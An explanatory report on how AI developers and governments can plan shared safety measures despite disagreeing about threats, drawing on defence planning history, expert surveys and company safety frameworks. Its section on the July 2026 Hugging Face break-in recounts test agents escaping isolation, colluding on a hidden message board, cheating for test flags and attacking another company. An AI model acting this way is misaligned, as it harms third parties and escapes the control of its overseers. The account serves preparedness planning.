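# Planning Shared AI Safety Measures When Developers and Governments Disagree About Likely Threats

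## What shared preparation involves and where capabilities-based planning came from

Shared AI safety preparation is the work that AI developers, governments and other bodies do together in advance to prevent or contain serious harm from AI systems. Those that agree to take part form a coalition, whether or not they sign a treaty. They prepare for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system, or a person using one, causes or nearly causes serious harm.

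Members of a coalition seldom rank dangers in the same order. For example, a government may fear AI-aided cyberattack most, while a developer worries most about loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot readily stop. Cyberattack, loss of control and AI-aided biological attack are all threat classes, or broad families of dangers. Neither member can prove the other wrong in advance, but both need a plan, and each will need the other's help to carry it out.

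Developers, governments and cloud providers need each other because none of them has everything required to respond to an incident. Developers have the models and the logs of what the models did. Governments have legal powers, such as the power to order a shutdown or compel disclosure. Cloud providers, the companies that rent out data centres, control much of the computing power that models run on. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine an unreleased model that copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud machines. They ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need. The developer might notice first, from its logs, but it has no authority over another company's machines. The cloud provider can stop the machines once it knows which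 ones are involved, and a government can compel a reluctant provider to do so if the law already allows it.

Preparation includes preventive measures, which make an incident less likely, and response measures, which limit the harm once one has begun. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release is a preventive measure. A single member can take many measures of both kinds alone. For example, a developer can retrain its own model without asking anyone. Shared planning concerns the measures that need at least two members, including some preventive ones. Several developers have adopted "if-then commitments", which are promises to apply stated safeguards once a model crosses a stated threshold. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the published thresholds differ substantially between developers, and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Confirmation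 is a matter for shared planning because a developer cannot provide it for itself.

### Two ways to plan

In threat-based planning, planners prepare for particular threats that they judge likely or severe. This is difficult for a divided coalition, because its members must agree on the threats before they can agree on how to prepare. In capabilities-based planning, planners ask what responders would have to be able to do across many possible threats. They then build the abilities that would be useful against many of them, setting priorities to stay within a limited budget.

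The government and the developer in the example might both want a way to find and shut down the machines running a dangerous model. This would help if criminals were using the model to break into hospitals or if the model were acting on its own, so the two members can pay for it together without agreeing on which is more likely. But the approach does not resolve every disagreement. Screening orders for synthetic DNA guards against biological attack and does little about other threats, so members who disagree about biological risk will still disagree about the screening.

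Planners turn to this approach under deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes that matter. A fire insurer can use long records to price its uncertainty, but a coalition whose members disagree has no shared estimate to work with, even if each member feels quite sure of its own.

AI researchers and emergency planners use the word "capability" differently. AI researchers usually mean something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software (a model capability). Emergency planners mean something responders can do, such as cutting off a model's access to computing power (a response capability). A coalition may need a new response capability because a model capability is growing.

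### From one opponent to many

The approach comes from American defence planning. For nearly four decades, starting under Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense in the 1960s, planners sized US forces against a "bounding threat", an opponent so demanding that forces able to meet it should also cope with lesser threats. They described it in one or two "point scenarios", each with a particular enemy, a fixed warning time and a schedule of events. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, a 2002 monograph from the research organisation RAND, Paul Davis calls this a trick that served reasonably well for many years. It worked because the Soviet Union challenged the United States worldwide, on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so preparing for it covered most of what the forces might need. After the Cold War, planners replaced the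 Soviet threat with two regional wars, against Iraq and North Korea, and assumed larger enemy forces than seemed likely to exist.

Davis argues that such scenarios, which many people took for worst cases, were severe in some respects and very optimistic in others. An enemy gives warning when it gathers a huge army, and planners who set the war in a familiar region could count on well-stocked bases. No single scenario strains every ability. Similarly, a coalition that rehearsed only the largest cyberattack it could imagine might never practise acting on faint and ambiguous evidence.

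The Department of Defense officially announced a shift from a "threat-based" to a "capabilities-based" model in its *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), which it had largely finished before the attacks of 11 September. It reasoned that nobody could know with confidence which state or group would threaten the United States decades later, but that planners could anticipate the means an opponent might use. They should therefore focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who it might be or where it might fight. The shift was only partial, since the Department still wanted forces able to defeat attacks in two theatres at overlapping times, and in later years it returned to planning around named rivals. It also used "capabilities" to mean both what adversaries might employ and what US forces would need, an ambiguity that also causes problems in discussions of AI.

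Davis regards the contrast with threat-based planning as a red herring. Nobody, he writes, seriously proposes spending nearly $400 billion a year to insure against the abstract possibility that some threat might arise somewhere. Capabilities-based planners still study threats closely, but they don't depend on one or a very few point scenarios. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) also faults the older analysis for that dependence. A coalition member that fears cyberattack can therefore keep studying it in detail, but its scenario becomes one of several and no longer determines the whole plan.

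### How the method works

Davis defines capabilities-based planning as planning, under uncertainty, to provide capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges and circumstances, within "an economic framework that necessitates choice". He puts uncertainty first because he considers it fundamental rather than a mere annoyance. The economic constraint is equally important because without it, planners could respond to every disagreement by promising to prepare for everything, and the method wouldn't help them choose between options.

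Planners start by listing many worries by name only. Davis's list has fifteen entries, from a North Korean invasion of the South to an American attack on drug lords in Latin America. He claims little for it except that it broadens the imagination.

Planners then vary the assumptions behind each named scenario. A war with Iraq might begin after a week's warning or an hour's, with strong allies or weak ones. Davis sorts the assumptions into six groups, including the political setting, the strategies on each side, the size of the forces and how well they fight, and suggests the standard of success as a seventh. Planners who do this learn that a scenario's name often matters much less than its details. Being ready for Iraq means being able to stop a fast-moving army very early, perhaps with minimal warning, and that ability is useful in other places too.

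This work produces a short list of missions that are hard, cut across scenarios and will not receive enough attention unless senior leaders insist. Davis wants planners to state these missions as outputs, such as halting an invasion, rather than inputs, such as aircraft and communications bandwidth. For an AI coalition, stopping a model within the hour would be an output, and a list of telephone numbers at cloud companies would be an input. Planners also break each mission into the parts it cannot succeed without. To halt an invasion, a force must deploy with its supplies, establish command and surveillance, suppress or evade the air defences, and attack the advancing army.

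Next, planners propose several ways of carrying out the mission and test each under widely varying conditions, which Davis calls exploratory analysis. They want to learn where an option does well, where it barely copes and where it fails, so a single score will not do. In one worked case the goal is to stop an armoured invasion within 100 kilometres. Five quantities vary:

- the attacker's average speed
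- the number of vehicles that the defenders must destroy before the attack halts
- the delay before they can strike, because of air defences
- the number of aircraft or equivalent weapons available on the first day
- the number of vehicles that each of these destroys per day

The defenders can achieve the goal if the attacker advances only 35 kilometres a day and halts after losing 1,000 vehicles, and if they deal with the air defences within a day and have at least 100 aircraft that each destroy four vehicles a day. They cannot achieve it if the attacker moves fast or the initial delay is long, which planners would miss if they looked only at the number of aircraft.

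In the last step, planners choose among the options by scoring each one in several categories, weighting the categories and comparing the total score with the cost. In an example with invented figures, Davis gives the existing force a score of 5.0 out of 10. A package of small smart bombs raises the score to 6.2 for $50 million, and a large package of command, communications and surveillance equipment raises it to 7.0 for $2 billion. The equipment package scores higher, but the bombs improve the score far more per dollar.

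Davis says there is no objective way to set the weights in such a table, so planners must use judgement. His remedy suits a divided coalition well. Planners repeat the exercise with about three sets of weights, each representing a respectable school of opinion, and look for options that rank high in all of them. Some options prove so valuable that even people who champion other projects would be embarrassed not to fund them. Where the rankings still conflict, somebody has to decide. Davis writes for a Secretary of Defense, who can make decisions without consensus. In a coalition of companies and governments, nobody has that authority unless the members agree to create it.

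Someone must also fit the parts together quickly. Davis treats rapid assembly as a separate ability that organisations acquire through doctrine and practice. He found it lacking in operations involving several US armed services, even though those services answer to one government.

Davis cites a case he took part in as evidence that this kind of planning can pay off. In 1979 he was lead author of a Defense Department study of possible conflicts in the Persian Gulf. The study led to ships that carried equipment for Marine brigades, faster sealift and a new headquarters, and planners stressed from the outset that the brigades could serve anywhere in the world. Their illustrative scenario was an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan they switched to the defence of Iran. The investments continued through a decade of attention to a war that did not happen, and US forces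 drew on them against Iraq in 1991. But the first scenario had been right, so the case also supports forecasting.

### Homeland security, then AI

American officials soon applied the method to civilian emergencies. In December 2003 President George W. Bush ordered a national preparedness goal for terrorist attacks, major disasters and other emergencies. The Department of Homeland Security released an interim version in March 2005 and described its approach in nearly Davis's words, including the clause about choice. In a chart from the same year (Department of Homeland Security, 2005), planners start with scenarios of what might happen, derive a list of tasks from them, and use the tasks to identify capabilities that federal, state, local and tribal bodies should maintain. The department published the final version of the goal, the *National Preparedness Guidelines*, in 2007. President Obama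 ordered further work on national preparedness policy in March 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System*.

This civilian version resembles an AI coalition more closely than the military original does, because the Department relied on state and local bodies outside its chain of command. Caudle (2005), in *Homeland Security Capabilities-Based Planning*, compared the Department's efforts with defence practice in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found its handling of those partners weak. Under a tight deadline, the Department had consultants draft voluminous material and then asked state and local officials for their reactions. Key officials pushed back, and there was confusion about the method's purpose. Caudle wrote only months after the interim goal appeared, so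 her evidence covers the launch and not the later results. The Department still had leverage, because federal preparedness money depended on state plans that fitted the goal. An AI coalition may have no comparable way to keep its members engaged.

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a small pilot that they describe as the first serious application of capabilities-based planning to AI. They rated what governments would need to be able to do, but did not settle how governments should share the work with developers and cloud providers.

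### The planner's tasks

For a coalition whose members disagree about threats, the work falls into this order:

1. Find out what the members disagree about, since a quarrel over likelihood calls for different treatment from a quarrel over whose losses matter most.
2. Decide how far to trust forecasts of particular threats, allowing for the ways in which AI differs from a fixed military opponent.
3. Work through a set of scenarios, meaning described courses of events that nobody need consider likely, to find the response capabilities that incidents would demand.
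4. Turn those into preparedness goals, each a stated level of response capability with a measure and a time limit.
5. Choose a package that members can accept while weighing threats differently. One test is regret, the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best available plan would have achieved there.
6. Assign duties and authority, and agree on triggers, the observable conditions that oblige a member to act.
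7. Test the plan, and revise it when a signpost appears, an observable change that the members have agreed in advance will oblige them to think again.

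## Finding out where developers and governments disagree

A coalition can prepare without agreeing on which threat comes first, but its planner still needs to know where the members differ and why. The planner therefore starts by writing a map of the disagreement that records, for each threat class, how far apart the members are, what kind of disagreement separates them, and what evidence, if any, would change their minds. Without this map, a government and a developer could spend months arguing over a probability when they mean different things by "catastrophe", or when they agree about the danger but not about who should pay to reduce it.

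### Five kinds of disagreement

Members can disagree about how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, when it might come, what the terms mean, and whose interests or values should count. Evidence helps resolve some of these disagreements much more than others.

Disputes about probability are easiest to narrow when similar events are on record. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts on 24 risks. It notes that some risks, such as cybercrime, have precedents that can partly anchor an estimate. The experts disagreed more about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones), dangerous model capabilities and the centralisation of power, which have no such precedents.

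Severity is partly factual. Investigators can count the hospitals that a cyberattack closed and estimate the cost. But planners also have to compare different kinds of loss, which requires value judgements. Saeri and colleagues put deaths, financial losses and damage to democratic norms on a single five-point scale, and concede that the levels may not match. Authoritarian lock-in, for instance, might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

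Disagreements about when a threat will arrive are resolved as time passes, but often too late to help planners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey from September 2026, put some questions to 25 specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of these, 33% said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapon development, 37% expected it to within two or three years, and 12% thought it unlikely ever to do so. The first two groups agree about the danger but may want to spend the money in different years.

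Members can settle a dispute about definitions without new evidence if somebody notices it. Anthropic (2026) describes a case from its own safety policy, which set a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities grow faster or that researchers become twice as productive. The company clarified that it meant faster growth in AI capabilities.

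The word "catastrophe" causes bigger problems because studies define it differently. Saeri and colleagues define it as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The national security survey used a threshold of 10 million deaths, and one forecasting tournament used 800 million. Saeri and colleagues report that tournament forecasters put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, while their own experts gave some individual risks a chance of more than 20%. The two groups probably do disagree, but part of the gap comes from the different thresholds.

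Evidence cannot settle a dispute about interests or values. Saeri and colleagues point out that whether a company supplying computing power should answer for harm that arises when other firms' AI systems interact depends on where one thinks liability should sit. Interests can also divide members who agree on every fact, because a developer that slows down to improve safety bears the competitive disadvantage while everyone shares the benefit. For this reason, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. A coalition has to handle such disputes by bargaining, compensating the members who lose out, or binding everyone to the same rule.

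Many disputes combine several kinds of disagreement. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious loss of control within five years at 20% and a government puts it at 2%. The planner asks what each counted and learns that the developer included any episode in which a model escaped its test environment, while the government included only episodes that caused deaths. Under the government's definition, the developer's estimate falls to 6%. The remaining gap, between 6% and 2%, is about probability, and the planner can ask what test result would narrow it. If the government then says it would not pay for shutdown drills even at 6%, the two also disagree about priorities, which was not apparent from the argument over numbers.

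### What surveys can tell the planner

Three recent surveys suggest where the gaps are likely to be, though none of them records the official view of any government or company.

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Their study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. For each risk in their own field, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and again assuming that both made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

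The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if nothing changed, and stayed above 10% for five even with the extra efforts. If nothing changed, dangerous model capabilities had the highest estimate at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and power centralisation at 18.0%. This order means little because the 95% intervals overlap so much, with a range of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous model capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation.

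All the experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts picked them, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the leading risk was picked only about twice as often as it would have been by chance. The experts thought many risks were serious but did not agree on which comes first. This is fairly good news for a coalition, because capabilities-based planning does not need an agreed order.

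The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and they rated only risks in fields they knew, which may worry them more than they worry other people. Some experts had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists national policymakers and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes among the participants, but it reports only aggregate results, so planners cannot use it to compare officials with developers.

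The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, surveyed 111 US national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 47% had worked in the Defense Department and 36% in the State Department. Asked for the top three threats to US national security, 72% included adversarial misuse of AI, such as its use to create biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation was the next most common answer.

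People can rank a threat low in such a survey and still believe it is real. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of the results, reports that 87% of respondents thought AI can infer sensitive information from open or commercially available data, but only 6% put this among their top three threats. Respondents did not dismiss loss of control either. A third expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050.

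The sample covers one country and mixes serving and former officials, who all gave their own views. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, supported the work. Some of the groups are tiny. For example, the 52% of weapons specialists who thought AI favours the attacker were 13 people. The answers may already be out of date, because the survey closed just before the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the lead author making this point at the survey's launch event.

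Mauro also quotes a biosecurity adviser who was surprised by how much the respondents agreed about AI and bioweapons. The adviser hears much less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. On this threat, the sharpest divide in a coalition may be between security officials and biologists, wherever they work.

AI researchers reported different concerns. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey emailed in June and July 2024 to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 10.6% wrote about malicious use, 9.9% about misuse and 8.8% about misinformation. Only 3.4% wrote about existential risk, the category for fears that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm.

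The other 97% may still take extreme risks seriously, because the question asked for only one worry and the researchers counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts a more direct question, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field's sample is small and includes safety researchers from a fellowship he belonged to, but the two results are compatible, since someone can take catastrophic risks seriously and still worry more about something else.

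O'Donovan and colleagues' results are a weak guide to what AI companies think, because about 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations and the response rate was 7.6%. Respondents employed by firms differed only a little from the rest. For example, somewhat more of them were worried about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%). Answers varied more with what respondents expected of the technology. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. When coalition members rank threats differently, it is therefore worth asking what each expects AI systems to be able to do in five years.

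### What official documents name

The planner has to get official positions from published documents. Many large developers have safety policies that list the threats they test for. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies most often list help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Fewer cover large-scale persuasion, models that copy themselves across servers, or models that deceive their developers. Only Cohere and NVIDIA list unlawful discrimination.

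OpenAI has two documents in force. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs its work on the most serious risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) shows how its practices fit new laws. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and it names four systemic risks that signatories must address.

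| Document | Threats it names include |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields, including AI |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
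| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 as listed by METR | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

OpenAI's legal document has the same four headings as the EU code, while its own *Preparedness Framework* has three tracked categories. OpenAI (2026) explains that the framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the newer document applies relevant parts of it to legal requirements. Planners would misread the company's view if they relied on either list alone. For instance, loss of control is not one of the three tracked categories, but in September 2026 the company warned that self-improving AI could leave people without practical control over how AI develops, according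 to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

Biological weapons appear in every row of the table, but the companies set different thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's "high" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic asks whether a model can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. At Microsoft, according to METR, a model also reaches the "high" level if it gives a meaningful boost to an expert with a doctorate who is developing a novel threat. The same model could meet one company's threshold but not another's, so two members can both report that they "track biological risk" and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

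These documents also change quickly, so every entry on the map needs a date. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework later that month, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test. Google DeepMind has since moved to version 3.1, which adds a lower tier of "tracked" levels that start an assessment before a risk becomes critical, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

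Governments share developers' concerns about weapons and cyberattacks, and have others. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the new body to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems for security flaws and covert influence. Britain had renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute that February, stressing weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, though the institute also studies loss of control. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, covers weapons and loss of control alongside harmful content, job losses and disruption of the social order.

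Some of these differences come from conflicting interests. American officials treat Chinese AI systems as a possible danger in themselves, and a Chinese member would be unlikely to accept that as a shared threat class. An official list is also a poor guide to what a government believes. Officials may omit a threat because they think it unlikely, because another agency deals with it, or because naming it would be awkward, so the planner has to ask them why it is missing.

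### Whether discussion closes the gap

A few good meetings might be enough to resolve disagreements if members disagreed mainly because they had not heard one another's arguments. Field's survey of experts gives some support to this explanation. The respondents fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as a potentially uncontrollable agent, and the least concerned were also the least familiar with safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. But low concern could instead explain the unfamiliarity, since people who doubt a danger have little reason to read about it.

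The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tested this more directly in 2023. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Of the 22 participants, half were concerned about AI and half were sceptical. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range forecasting questions. Over several weeks, the two sides exchanged arguments and looked for cruxes, which here meant questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change the participants' minds the most.

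The two groups' forecasts barely changed. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. By the participants' own figures, resolving even one of the best cruxes would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute little of the disagreement to misunderstanding or to different forecasts for the next few years, and more of it to different longer-run expectations and basic differences in outlook.

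The two sides came much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%. So much of their apparent dispute over whether AI is dangerous was about when the harm would come and what would count as harm. A planner can find this out only by asking the question in more than one form.

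Coalition members planning for the next few years may find it easier to agree about nearer and smaller events than the 22 people who debated human extinction did, but large disagreements also remained after three rounds of the Delphi study, which asked about the next five years. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases where they rated a group "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, but on only 14% of those they rated "moderately vulnerable". They also remained sharply divided over the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve these disagreements, but the Forecasting Research Institute's results make that doubtful for the deepest ones. It is safer to use discussion to clear up misunderstandings and identify the disputes that remain, and to expect many of those to last.

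### A procedure for eliciting members' views

The Delphi study is a workable model, but a coalition needs to adapt it because its members are few and have something at stake. A neutral coordinator can run the exercise in five steps.

1. **Fix the questions.** The coordinator writes down each threat class, what counts as serious harm, the period in question and the safeguards that everyone should assume. Saeri and colleagues described their "pragmatic mitigations" only briefly, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.
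2. **Collect private estimates.** Several people from each member, ideally from different departments, work alone and spread 100 points across the levels of harm. In a separate question, they state how much risk they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology asked about both, and 61% of those who answered put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Keeping the questions apart stops a forecast from being confused with a value judgement.
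3. **Share reasons before scores.** Everyone explains their estimates in writing, and the coordinator circulates the explanations without names or numbers. Readers can then weigh an argument before they know whether it came from a regulator or a rival, or how extreme a figure it supports. This departs from the Delphi study, where experts received the reasons together with charts of the scores.
4. **Discuss the largest gaps.** For each one, the members decide which of the five kinds of disagreement they are dealing with. Each side restates the other's argument until the other accepts the summary, and then names a finding that would change its own estimate. A government that relies on secret intelligence can at least say that it does, so that others know why its figure is high.
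5. **Collect second estimates, again in private.** The coordinator records both rounds and the full spread of answers. An average would be misleading, since the average of 2% and 20% is a figure that neither member believes.

Anonymity is hard to keep in a coalition of six members, because people will recognise one another's arguments. Members may also adjust their answers to suit their interests. For example, a developer has a reason to give a low estimate of cyber risk if it expects a high one to increase its bill. The coordinator can reduce this incentive by collecting the first estimates before anyone discusses who will pay. Officials may not be free to contradict their government's published position, but they can give two answers, the official one and their own. If the two differ widely, the planner should record both.

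## How AI threats differ from a fixed adversary

Even when coalition members agree about an AI threat, they have less to plan around than they would with a long-standing military opponent. Such an opponent has a known identity and location, forces that analysts can count, weapons that take years to build, and intentions that analysts can study. AI threats lack some of these features and have others only in part. Defence planners adopted capabilities-based planning after they lost such an opponent, but they still made assumptions that do not hold for AI.

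### What a fixed adversary gives a planner

For most of the Cold War, American planners prepared to fight the Soviet Union and its allies. Satellites let analysts count tanks, divisions and missile silos. A new tank or aircraft took years to design and produce in quantity, which gave planners time to respond. A ground attack on Western Europe would almost certainly cross Germany, by routes the defenders could study in advance. Soviet intentions were harder to judge, but analysts had decades of speeches, exercises and military writings to work from.

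Because so much was settled, planners could work out in detail what they needed to meet their bounding threat. The United States aimed to have ten divisions in Europe within ten days of a decision to reinforce. Planners could use that goal to calculate how much equipment to store in Germany, how many transport aircraft they needed, and how many warships it would take to protect supplies crossing the Atlantic. In late 1990 the US Army used part of this force in a smaller war, moving an armoured corps from Germany to Saudi Arabia to fight Iraq.

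Cold War planners still made mistakes. In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead. Because the planners knew whose missiles to count, better observation could correct the error.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 the staff of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, had to fight off an unidentified attacker, which turned out to be a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools, sometimes for days, without a person directing each step. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability by asking agents to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, known as a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but many of them found ways to exchange messages and get online,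 and then broke into Hugging Face.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI examining the evidence. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July, and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which no person had told any of them to carry out. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

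The apparent motive was to cheat on the test. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the permitted way, and OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to get the flags by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. On 21 July, OpenAI had instead described the models as looking for solutions to the test. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents obtained the flags, so the break-in did not improve their results.

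Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But at the attack's height, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in.

The counts are more reliable than the explanation of the motive. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to analyse them. They did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

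Hugging Face had to respond before anyone knew where the attack came from. Its staff detected and contained the intrusion, brought in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack run entirely by AI agents, but the company still did not know which model powered them. On 19 July an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems led OpenAI staff to the agents, and the next day they connected them to the Hugging Face attack. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

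OpenAI then withdrew the research model from use and asked the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of events. It also contacted the owners of other services where the agents had used exposed accounts. The agents had reached the internet through software that needed repair, and OpenAI contacted its maker as well.

OpenAI could have responded earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, security staff opened an incident and began repairs. But the leaders in charge did not know about the message board, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

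### Identity, numbers and speed

American planners knew that a Soviet attack would come from outside their alliance. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and both companies are likely members of an AI coalition. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, but for several days neither company knew that the other held the rest of the evidence. In a coalition, the member best able to explain an incident may also be the one that disclosure would harm most.

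An AI opponent's forces are hard to count because their size depends on how many copies of a model someone chooses to run. OpenAI, for example, launched tens of thousands of agents for its ExploitGym experiments. The number of agents also doesn't measure what they can do together. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a very long time.

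A model can also belong to several threat classes at once. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity and "high" for AI self-improvement and for biological and chemical threats. Unlike a tank division, which cannot sink ships, a single model could be involved in a cyberattack, a biological attack and a loss of control. Planners cannot treat these as separate opponents with separate odds, because if someone gets around one model's safeguards, several threats may grow together.

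Model capabilities can also change faster than a government can buy equipment. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in game-like environments without instructions, so a system has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the test launched on 25 March 2026, people scored 100% and the leading AI systems scored 0.26%, according to *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by ARC Prize, which runs the test.

The later scores depend on which of two setups ARC Prize used. In the standard setup, every model works through the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, a model can also use its developer's own methods for preserving earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one in September. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, respectively, in November, according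 to ARC Prize results cited in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A change to the scoring rules in April also raised scores marginally, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

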